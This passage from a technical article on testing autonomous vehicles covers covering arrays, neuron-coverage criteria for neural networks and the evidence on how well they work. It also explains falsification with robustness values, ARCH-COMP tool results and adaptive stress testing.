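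Higher strengths need many more tests. The next table shows the counts for the crossing example. The third column is 4ᵗ, the number of ways to set any t factors, and no array can have fewer tests than this. The last column is calculated from random tests. If the tester picks every value at random, each test has a 1 in 4ᵗ chance of containing a given combination, so N tests leave an average of M(1 − 4⁻ᵗ)ᴺ of the M combinations uncovered. Once this average falls below one, at least one set of N tests must cover every combination, so an array of that size exists.

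| Factors combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Minimum in principle | Tests known to be enough by this calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 16 | 125 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 64 | about 710 |
| 4 | 1.24 million | 256 | about 3,600 |
| 5 | 15.9 million | 1,024 | about 17,000 |
| 6 | 159 million | 4,096 | about 77,000 |

Seventy-seven thousand encounters of ten seconds each take nine days of simulated time.

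Software usually finds smaller arrays than the random calculation gives. According to NIST (2008), a program called IPOG-F produced the arrays in its public tables. Programs of this family start with a few factors and add the rest one at a time. For each new factor, they choose values in the existing tests that cover the most new combinations, then add tests for the combinations that remain. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* (2008) has an array of 6,015 tests that covers all four-way combinations of 20 six-valued factors. That is 4.6 times the theoretical minimum, but less than a third of the roughly 20,000 tests given by the random calculation. If the ratio to the minimum were the same for four-valued factors, four-way coverage of the crossing example would take about 1,200 tests. It might take fewer, since NIST's arrays are sometimes substantially larger than the best known ones, according to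 Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*.

Covering arrays can find some rare failures much faster than random driving. The car in the crossing example fails once in 10 million encounters. Suppose it fails whenever two factors both take unusual values, each of which occurs independently in 1 of every 3,162 encounters. A tester who samples encounters from real use will need about 10 million of them to see the first failure, but the 38-test array is certain to include a test that fails, as long as both values are on the list.

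Now suppose that a failure with the same rate occurs only when 12 factors all take particular values, each of which occurs in about 26% of encounters. Those 12 factors have 16.8 million combinations, and even a six-way array of 77,000 tests contains less than 0.5% of them, so it would probably miss the failure.

### How many factors a failure needs

Since 1999, NIST researchers have collected evidence from conventional software on how many conditions must hold together for a failure to occur. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system that manages scientific data. One condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two or fewer for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%, according to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*.

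Earlier studies also found that one or two conditions triggered most failures. Wallace and Kuhn reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls and found 109 cases with enough detail to count the conditions involved. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of these. For example, one ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. None of the 109 failures needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

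Kacker and Kuhn later wrote in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody had reported a failure involving more than six variables. NIST now calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

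Pairwise testing needs fewer tests and has done well in practice. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) compared it with hand-chosen tests in ten projects and found that it detected 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. But Kuhn and colleagues estimated in 2010 that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

The pattern makes sense given how people write programs. A fault is often in code that runs only when a few nested conditions hold, such as pressure below 10 and volume above 300. A programmer has to write each additional condition, and code that depends on seven separate conditions at once is unusual.

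The data probably understate how often complex failures occur. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 lacked the detail needed to count the conditions, and engineers may find complicated failures harder to explain. If all 233 had needed more than two conditions, pairwise testing would have caught only 31% of the recalled faults. The true share is probably much higher, but the 97% applies only to the other 109 recalls.

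None of the 329 reports describes a failure involving seven or more conditions, but this is also limited evidence. If the reports are a fair sample, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that such failures make up less than about 0.9% of the total. That bound is reassuring for a database, but a car must almost never fail, and the remaining 0.9% could include the faults that matter most.

### Whether the finding carries over to learned components

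The programs in these studies were hand-written, and Kuhn and colleagues concluded in 2004 that other classes of software would need many more studies. The data therefore don't support a six-factor limit for neural networks, and there are reasons to doubt that such a limit exists.

A network that detects pedestrians has no written conditions to count, and all 20 factors can affect its input at once. Suppose the network gives a pedestrian a score of 100, each factor at its worst value lowers the score by 5 points, and the software ignores scores below 40. The car then misses the pedestrian only when at least 13 factors are at their worst. A six-way array is not guaranteed to find this failure, but it probably would, because it contains tens of thousands of combinations and about 1 in 5,400 of all possible combinations fails. The array would almost certainly miss a failure that occurred only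 when 13 factors took one exact set of values.

Tests of real cars can reveal interactions between factors, but they can't establish how many factors must combine to cause a failure. The Subaru's only failure in Kidd and Spivey's tests involved an interaction between clothing and light, but the tests varied only three factors, so they could not have revealed an interaction among four or more.

*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6,122 simulated drives by a lane-keeping system, half of which ended with the car leaving its lane. Classifiers were trained to predict the outcome from the shape of the road, the car's behaviour, or both. Those that used both did best, so each carried information that the other lacked. The behaviour data include speed and steering, which are available only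 during or after a drive, so a tester can't simply set them in advance like lighting. The result does not show how many conditions have to coincide for the car to fail.

Timing is a separate difficulty that also affects hand-written control software. In the 2004 review, the system most like an automated driver was Remote Agent, an expert system that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two types of bug in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues expected the method to work less well for real-time software and other programs whose tests depend on sequences of events.

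The pedestrian histories show why. A tester can treat each of the ten seconds as a factor with three values, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* gives 14 as the smallest number of tests needed to include every pair of actions at every pair of seconds. But a pedestrian who walks for three seconds, hesitates and then runs back follows a particular sequence of five actions, one per second. Any five seconds have 243 possible sequences, and 14 tests cover at most 6% of them. The danger in the Tempe crash also came from the order and timing of the label changes.

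Kuhn and colleagues describe another type of array, in which any t events occur in every possible order across the tests. Two tests are enough for pairs of events, because the second can run all the events of the first in reverse. These arrays don't cover the time between events, though a difference of half a second can determine whether a car hits someone.

### Comparing training data with operating data

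*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate the share of t-way combinations that any existing set of tests contains, even if the set wasn't designed as a covering array. For driving, the set could be a year of recorded encounters, provided someone has labelled each one with its light, weather and other factors.

For a learned component, it is also useful to know whether the system meets combinations in use that were missing from its training data. Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker proposed a measure for this in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021). If T is the set of t-way combinations in the training data and O the set in the operating data, then

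coverage difference = number of combinations in O but not in T / number of combinations in O

Suppose the training data contain only encounters like tests 1 to 4 in the small array above, and the car in service meets all five. The training data include every value of each factor, such as both dark and lit roads, so the difference for single factors is zero. But three of the 24 pairs in the operating data, all involving a pedestrian from the near side, are missing from the training data, so the pairwise difference is 12.5%. For triples, it is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

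The measure depends on the order in which the two sets are compared. Every combination in the training data also occurs in service, so reversing the order gives a difference of zero. A network trained on the service data and used only in the conditions of the original training data would encounter no new combinations of the listed factors.

Networks often handle combinations that were missing from their training data, and they sometimes fail on combinations that were included. The difference also does not account for frequency, so a pair that the fleet met once counts as much as one it meets every day. Developers can use the result to decide what to test or collect next, but they cannot get a failure rate from it.

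### What full coverage establishes

ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the defined operating domain to analyse how much of it they cover. If a developer reports 100% six-way coverage with no failures, this means only that, for each listed combination of six values, the system passed at least one test containing it.

One pass per combination is weak evidence when the outcome varies, as it did for the Subaru when the mannequin wore reflective strips at 10 lux. If the car has a one-in-three chance of failing under those conditions, a single test has a two-in-three chance of recording a pass. Results can also vary between runs of the same simulated test, and Aliashrafi Jodat counts this flakiness among the main problems of simulators for cyber-physical systems.

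Full coverage also leaves the values between the chosen ones untested. Suppose the car drives at 40 km/h and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second. A car 4.5 metres long takes 0.4 seconds to pass a point, and the pedestrian needs 1.3 seconds to cross the car's 1.8-metre width. If the car never brakes, they collide only when the pedestrian sets off within a window of about 1.7 seconds. Four starting times 2.5 seconds apart can all miss that window, in which case the car would pass all four tests at these speeds even if it never detected the pedestrian. Testers can use finer steps around the dangerous moment, but they need a mathematical guarantee to rule out failures between the steps.

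The test results also don't measure how often the car would fail in use, because a covering array deliberately contains rare values far more often than they occur on the road. If 2 of the 38 pairwise tests fail, that doesn't mean the car fails in 5% of real encounters. If none fail, the rule of three can't be used to put an upper bound on the failure rate. Similarly, when coverage is 99%, the missing combinations may be ones that never occur or ones that occur every evening.

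Testers can also remove combinations from the list by mistake. They have to exclude impossible ones, such as fresh snow at 25°C, because no test could cover them. But a team that doesn't account for jaywalking, as Uber's didn't, might also exclude every combination in which a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, and still report full coverage.

Some conditions are never listed. ISO accepts that no practical definition of an operating domain covers everything a vehicle may meet where it is deployed. The Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and a conversion in the software could not handle the larger number. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a single condition triggered that failure. Testing each value on its own would have found it, but only if the list had included the higher velocity.

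A coverage percentage can therefore fall without any change in the tests or the car. Suppose a tester has covered all six-way combinations of the 20 factors in the crossing example, then learns of a 21st factor with four values, such as how dirty the camera is. If the camera was clean in every test, the same tests now cover 93% of the pairs and 79% of the six-way combinations.

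## Coverage measured inside the neural network

A neural network has a fixed number of parts, whereas a list of operating conditions may always be incomplete. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers set in training, adds them up and passes the result to the next layer. Since 2017, researchers have tried to judge a set of tests by how much of the network it uses. They took the idea from conventional software testing, where aviation applies it most strictly.

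### How aviation measures coverage of code

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires more thorough coverage the more harm a failure could do. Where a failure could destroy the aircraft, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). This means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and either its wheels are up or it is descending fast. Four tests are enough:

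| Test | Low | Wheels up | Descending fast | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the descent. The alarm changes within each pair. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ tests.

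Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests exercise. If the tests miss some code, then a test is missing, nobody wrote down the requirement behind that code, or the code has no purpose, and engineers know what to do in each case.

Line coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network, because a single image can run practically every line of its code. Images differ in which neurons they activate and how strongly.

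### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that meet this condition. Take three neurons from a pedestrian detector, with outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
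|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1: pedestrian in white, daylight | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Image 2: pedestrian in black, dusk | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0, the two images cover all three neurons. With a threshold of 0.2, they cover A and B (67%), and with a threshold of 0.5, they cover only A (33%).

The choice of threshold changes measured coverage just as much in real networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports coverage for eight networks at four thresholds. Average coverage by the original test images was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without its threshold, and a network's requirements don't determine which threshold is right.

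Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their tool takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image, for example by changing the lighting, until the networks disagree and new neurons become active. The disagreement serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the altered images. In 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool found thousands of errors, including cases where a self-driving car would have steered into a guard rail.

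The comparison with code is still popular. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that tests are more likely to find a program's faults when they cover more of its statements, and that neuron activity should play the same role in a network as statements do in a program.

### Finer measures

DeepGauge, a set of coverage criteria published by Lei Ma and colleagues in 2018, uses the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training. *k*-multisection coverage divides each range into *k* equal sections and measures the fraction of sections that the tests reach. If neurons A, B and C all ranged from 0 to 1 in training and *k* is 10, the two images reach two sections for A, two for B and one for C, so coverage is 5 of 30, or 17%.

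Neuron boundary coverage is the share of the neurons' upper and lower limits that the tests have crossed. Neither image crosses a limit, so coverage is 0%. A third image that raised A to 1.2 would cross one of the six limits. Another DeepGauge criterion counts the neurons that have been among the most active in their layer for at least one test.

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapts MC/DC to neural networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. One of its four criteria, sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Between the two inputs, the earlier neuron changes sign, the others in its layer keep their signs, and the later neuron also changes sign. If two adjacent layers have 1,000 neurons each, there are a million such pairs. Two ordinary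 photographs seldom differ in the sign of exactly one neuron in a layer, so testers usually have to construct the inputs by computer.

These criteria have the same form as MC/DC but lack its link to requirements. If no test has switched a particular neuron, the tester doesn't know whether the problem is in the tests, the requirements or the neuron itself.

Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, compares the network's activity on a new image with its activity on the training images. The software records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. One version estimates how densely the training points lie around the new point and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The other uses distances. In the form given by Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network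 Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, it is

surprise = distance to the nearest training image with the predicted label / distance to the nearest training image with any other label

Suppose a network labels a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. The nearest "vehicle" in the training data is 4 units away and the nearest image with another label is 5 units away, which gives a ratio of 0.8. For an ordinary car, the distances might be 1 and 5, which gives 0.2. The higher score means the woman's image is closer to the border between labels.

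The tester measures coverage by dividing the range of possible surprise scores into intervals and counting how many contain at least one test. Kim, Feldt and Yoo wanted tests with high surprise scores, but not too high, since an image of random noise would also score highly.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Tools such as DeepXplore find many errors while raising coverage, but this does not show that the coverage helped. DeepXplore also searches directly for images on which networks disagree, and that search could find the errors by itself. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the search is the more likely explanation. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples (images altered to make a network fail) throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, where natural images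 were very sparse. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

Harel-Canada and colleagues separated the two effects by varying the weight given to coverage in the search. They used four networks that read handwritten digits, two that classify small photographs and two that predict steering angles from a car's camera. They produced 2,095 test sets, each starting from 100 images. Two standard attack algorithms altered the images to cause errors, and an extra term in the calculation favored changes that spread activity across more neurons.

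Sets with higher coverage did not consistently contain more images that the networks got wrong, as they should have if coverage measured the power to find faults. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Both strong positive correlations came from the same digit-recognition network under one attack. Under the other attack, that network's corresponding correlations were weakly negative. For the two steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

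The attacks succeeded on 65% of images when coverage had no weight, and on 35% when it had the most weight. Part of this drop comes from the design, because an algorithm that pursues two goals usually does worse on each. The weak correlations are harder to attribute to the design.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that optimizing for coverage can distort a test set. They started with equal numbers of all ten digits and altered the images until coverage rose by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more of that network's neurons, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make other digits resemble an 8.

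Neuron coverage would miss combinations even in a network with one neuron per object. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture containing both gives full coverage, and the tester may never find out what the network does with a stop sign alone. There are 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns for n neurons, but neuron coverage doesn't measure how many of them have been tested.

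Yan and colleagues examined a different link, between coverage and a network's quality after developers fix its errors. They used eight image classifiers trained on digits, small photographs and house numbers. In each of ten steps, they added 250 adversarial examples to the training data, chosen to raise coverage as much as possible, and retrained the network. Coverage kept rising, but none of their measures of robustness improved steadily. The correlations between 12 coverage measures, including surprise adequacy, and the robustness measures were mostly close to zero.

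Yan and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, a tool that uses coverage to choose its next test, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes pixels in whatever direction most increases the network's error. Each method generated 1,000 images per network. PGD caused errors on 89% to 100% of its images, and DeepHunter on 62% to 94%. When they restricted PGD so that coverage could barely change, it still caused errors almost every time. A network can therefore have many failures that barely raise coverage.

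After retraining on DeepHunter's coverage-guided images, seven of the eight networks had at most about 1% accuracy on PGD images. Retraining on PGD images did not reliably improve accuracy on DeepHunter's images, so retraining helped mainly against the kind of alteration used in the training images.

Both 2020 studies count each error on a digitally altered image as a fault. A test set in which 90 images fail for the same reason therefore scores higher than one in which ten images fail for ten different reasons, although a developer would learn more from the second. Neither study measured how well coverage finds natural corner cases, such as black clothing on a wet road. Their results show that high coverage does not reliably indicate a good test set, but not whether some coverage measure would work better on natural images.

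### Attempts to repair the measure

One response was to measure more than whether each neuron is on or off. Yuan and colleagues' Neural Coverage (2023) measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In their experiments, it outperformed older criteria. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that Neural Coverage lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to invent surprise adequacy, another criterion for testing neural networks.

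In their example, two tests make one neuron output +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring any test that reduces the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Running the tests with smaller outputs first gives 62.5, while running those with larger outputs first gives 100. In experiments, changing only the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

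The score also has no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a percentage or used to decide when to stop testing. The older threshold criteria avoid these problems because a neuron, once covered, stays covered. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure without these problems may be possible, but it could take a lot of computation.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) also applied the criteria to TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft on the ground. But results for such networks provide little evidence about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

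### Coverage as a guide for the search

Testers can use coverage to find more varied tests without claiming that a high figure certifies a test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues object to making neuron coverage the sole objective, and recommend also searching for realistic inputs and varied outputs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion than the other studies, finding that neuron-based measures and measures that do not count parts of the network complement each other.

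The case for using coverage to guide testing is strongest when a learned component controls a machine over time. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, trained neural controllers for nine systems, including cruise control, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. They found that existing falsification tools, which search for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement, were not effective enough on these controllers. The tools use only how close the system comes to breaking the requirement to guide their search, and don't use the network's internal activity.

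FalsifAI, a tool by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, uses eight coverage criteria that take time into account. Under one of them, a neuron counts as covered if its output rises by more than a set amount within a set interval. In a cruise controller, sudden braking by the car ahead might cover neurons that steady driving never would, even if their outputs stay within the usual range.

FalsifAI alternates between an outer search for inputs that increase coverage and an inner search near those inputs for a violation. Lyu's *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* reports results on six cruise-control models, with 30 attempts on each. FalsifAI succeeded much more often than Breach and S-TaLiRo, two established falsification tools. It did about as well as or better than a method guided by spatial coverage, so part of its gain over Breach and S-TaLiRo may come simply from spreading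 the search more widely.

If FalsifAI produces a run in which the car gets too close to the one ahead, anyone can replay the run and check the distance without relying on the coverage figure. But a search that finds no such run is not evidence of safety, even if coverage was high.

### Covering hazards and relations instead

Neuron coverage would miss much of what went wrong in Tempe even if it worked perfectly, because the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions was outside the perception network.

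In their 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose measuring coverage of what happens in the scene. This requires a symbolic world model, which explicitly describes the objects present, their properties and their relations, such as "pedestrian behind parked van". The tester records which objects, relations and changes of state have occurred in the tests, and keeps a second list of hazards, known failure modes and traffic violations. They also propose concentrating tests near the limits of safe operation, for example where a dirty camera forces the car into a reduced mode.

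For the crossing example, a short list of hazards might include:

- a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked van
- a pedestrian turning back halfway across
- the label of an object in the car's path changing twice within a second
- a second pedestrian following the first after the car starts to move

If the tests have produced three of the four events, coverage is 75%, and the tester knows which one to set up next. Unlike the operating conditions in a covering array, these events can depend on what the car does during the run, so the tester has to check afterwards whether they occurred. Part of the Tempe failure is a direct example of the third hazard.

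A list of hazards, like a list of operating conditions, can be incomplete. The description of the scene can also be wrong. If it comes from the car's own perception, a pedestrian the network misses will also be missing from the coverage count. In simulation, the tester can avoid this by taking the objects and their positions from the simulator. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the world model. Their proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been shown to find more faults.

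### What a tester can conclude from each number

The figures below are invented, but show how little or how much each type of result supports:

| Result | What the tester can say |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage of 95% at a threshold of 0.2 | At least one test pushed each of 95% of the neurons above 0.2. |
| 10-section coverage of 80% | The tests reached 80% of the sections into which the neurons' training ranges were divided. |
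| Boundary coverage of 5% | The tests took neurons past 5% of the limits seen in training. |
| Sign-sign coverage of 60% | For 60% of neuron pairs in adjacent layers, two tests showed that switching the first can switch the second. |
| Surprise of 0.8 for one image | The image is almost as close to training images with another label as to those with its predicted label, so a person should check it. |
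| Hazard coverage of 75% | Three of the four listed hazards occurred at least once. |

If the system passed every test, each coverage percentage supports a claim about the items covered, but not about how often the system will fail in operation. The tests don't follow the operational profile, and no neuron has a known failure frequency.

Neuron coverage figures also apply to only one trained network. Retraining changes every neuron's weights, so neuron 412 may respond to something else in the next release, and testers have to measure coverage again. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that this can be a burden when developers retrain often. A list of hazards keeps its meaning across releases, although each new release still has to pass the tests.

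## Searching for failures with an optimiser

Covering arrays and coverage criteria spread tests across a list of items to be covered. A tester who mainly wants to find failures can instead use the result of each run to choose the next one. Falsification tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo do this by measuring how close each run came to breaking the requirement, because knowing only that a run passed does not help them choose the next one.

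### From a requirement to a number

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals change over time. The usual version for physical systems, Signal Temporal Logic, combines limits on signals with words such as "always" and "eventually". A standard rule uses the formula to give each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it.

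Take the requirement that the car always stay more than 2 metres away from the pedestrian. If d(t) is the distance between them at time t, then

robustness = minimum over time of (d(t) − 2)

A run in which the car gets no closer than 5.0 metres has a value of +3.0, and one in which it comes within 2.3 metres has a value of +0.3. Both runs pass, but the second is a better starting point for further search. A run with a closest distance of 1.8 metres has a value of −0.2 and breaks the requirement, although the oracle in the crossing example would pass it because nobody was hit.

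An "always" requirement takes its minimum value over time, because one violation is enough to break it. An "eventually" requirement takes the maximum, because it only has to be met once. Two requirements joined by "and" take the lower of their two values, and "not" reverses the sign.

### The loop

The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a value for every parameter.
2. Simulate the run.
3. Compute its robustness value.
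4. Stop if the value is negative. Otherwise, use the results so far to choose again, until the budget runs out.

Some inputs, such as pressure on a pedal, vary during the run. The tester usually specifies their values at a few moments, and the software fills in the rest. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a model of a car with an automatic transmission, which must not exceed 120 mph in its first 20 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle over 50 seconds and three describe the brake. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 mph in those 20 seconds, and the robustness value is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 mph and the value falls to −0.21.

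Describing the pedal this way makes the search manageable but rules out some runs. With throttle points about eight seconds apart, no search can find a failure that needs two quick presses of the pedal.

### How the next run is chosen

Robustness values can jump, and a tester usually can't calculate their gradient through a large simulator, so most search methods use only the values themselves.

Simulated annealing changes one input slightly and keeps the change if the robustness value falls. If the value rises, it keeps the change with probability e^(−increase/temperature), so that it can escape a local minimum. At a temperature of 1, it accepts an increase of 0.5 about 61% of the time. It lowers the temperature as the search goes on, and at 0.1 it accepts the same increase less than 1% of the time.

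Evolutionary search works with a group of inputs. It keeps the ones with the lowest values, then combines or alters them to make the next group. A popular variant, CMA-ES, draws inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it towards the inputs with the lowest values.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far, and the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested input. Suppose it predicts +0.5 ± 0.1 (mean ± standard deviation) for an input close to earlier runs and +1.0 ± 1.0 for one far from them. The distant input has the higher predicted value, but its actual value has a 16% chance of being below zero, compared with almost no chance for the nearby input.

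When a single simulation takes hours, the tester can build a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulator, and search that for failures instead. The tool ARIsTEO runs each predicted failure on the original model. If the failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses the result to correct the surrogate and searches again.

### Results from the annual competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, compares these methods on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools. Each tool made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. An organiser replayed many of the reported failures to check them.

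The next table shows three of the requirements, with a fixed format for the inputs. One is the 120 mph limit. Under another, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 50 mph for the first 8 seconds. The third concerns a pacemaker. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, then the average number of simulations in those successful attempts.

| Method (tool) | 120 mph limit | Engine and speed | Pacemaker |
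|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | 10 (472) | 6 (576) |
| Surrogate model (ARIsTEO) | 0 | 4 (982) | 7 (784) |
| Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | 0 | 9 (294) | 10 (130) |
| Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | 5 (1,132) | 6 (782) | 10 (201) |
| Tree search with CMA-ES (ForeSee) | 8 (473) | 10 (252) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 (31) | 10 (53) | not reported |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 (1) | 9 (317) | 10 (5) |

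Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner, and the table shows that performance varied by requirement. ForeSee did well on both car requirements but never found a violation of the pacemaker requirement. Random sampling beat several guided methods on the engine requirement. Many optimisers struggle to violate the 120 mph limit because the car exceeds it by only 0.2 mph even at full throttle, so several inputs must be almost exactly at their bounds at the same time.

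The simulation counts leave out some of the work. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a separate search objective for every requirement, while ConBO-LS's 1,500 simulations had to cover all the requirements for a model. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Corso and colleagues, points out that the tool falsify needed just one simulation on some problems in the 2019 competition, but only after training.

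The pacemaker model triggers a heartbeat when the heart does not produce one in time. Over ten seconds, it must count at least 8 paced beats and never more than 15. The search varies the minimum heart rate between 50 and 90 beats per minute. At 50, ten seconds allow for 8.3 beats, so one late beat could break the requirement. ATheNA, whose hand-written objective favours low rates, succeeded every time. Because the count is a whole number, many small changes to the rate do not change the robustness value, which may explain why ForeSee failed. The model is a simple research controller, so its failures are not evidence about pacemakers on the market.

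### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures are not useful to find. For example, no driver could avoid an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for each disturbance, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's change of direction. Suppose the car in the crossing example can hit the pedestrian in two ways. In one, she hesitates (probability 0.05) and the camera loses her in two consecutive frames (0.1 each), for a combined probability of 0.0005. In the other, she sprints in front of the car at the last moment (0.0001). The method should return the first, which is the more likely failure.

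To get there, the software runs many simulations and receives a reward at each step:

- during the run, the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without a failure, minus the distance by which it missed

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the hesitation path scores −7.6 before the bonus and the sprint scores −9.2. The bonus must be large enough for either collision to outscore a harmless run. Such a run might score −1.5, made up of −0.5 for ordinary disturbances and −1 for missing the pedestrian by a metre. With a bonus of 5, the hesitation path would score −2.6, and the search would settle on the harmless run. With a bonus of 100, both collisions would score above 90.

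Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. Flight tests can't replace this kind of search because, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers fly only a small number of scripted encounters, and only ones in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout. In the simulator, Lee and colleagues could search directly for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

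Lee and colleagues could not read the internal state of the ACAS X software, which came as a compiled program. They controlled the simulated encounters through the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, the starting numbers that determine its random choices. The same sequence of seeds always replays the same encounter, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't improve a seed by changing it slightly. They instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences and mostly extends the branches with the best rewards, but gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried.

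They tested encounters involving two or three aircraft and passed the results to the ACAS X developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. A developer can compare two releases in the same way to find failures that an update introduced.

The search result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent once the state of the simulation is known. But if dirt on the lens makes the camera miss a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next as well. If the chance of one miss is 0.1, the chance of two in a row is then closer to 0.1 than to the 0.01 that independence implies. Unless the simulation includes the dirt, the search will rank this failure as less likely than it is. Even with correct probabilities,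 the search finds only one likely path to failure, and estimating the total probability of failure requires other methods.

### Searching for new states instead of failures

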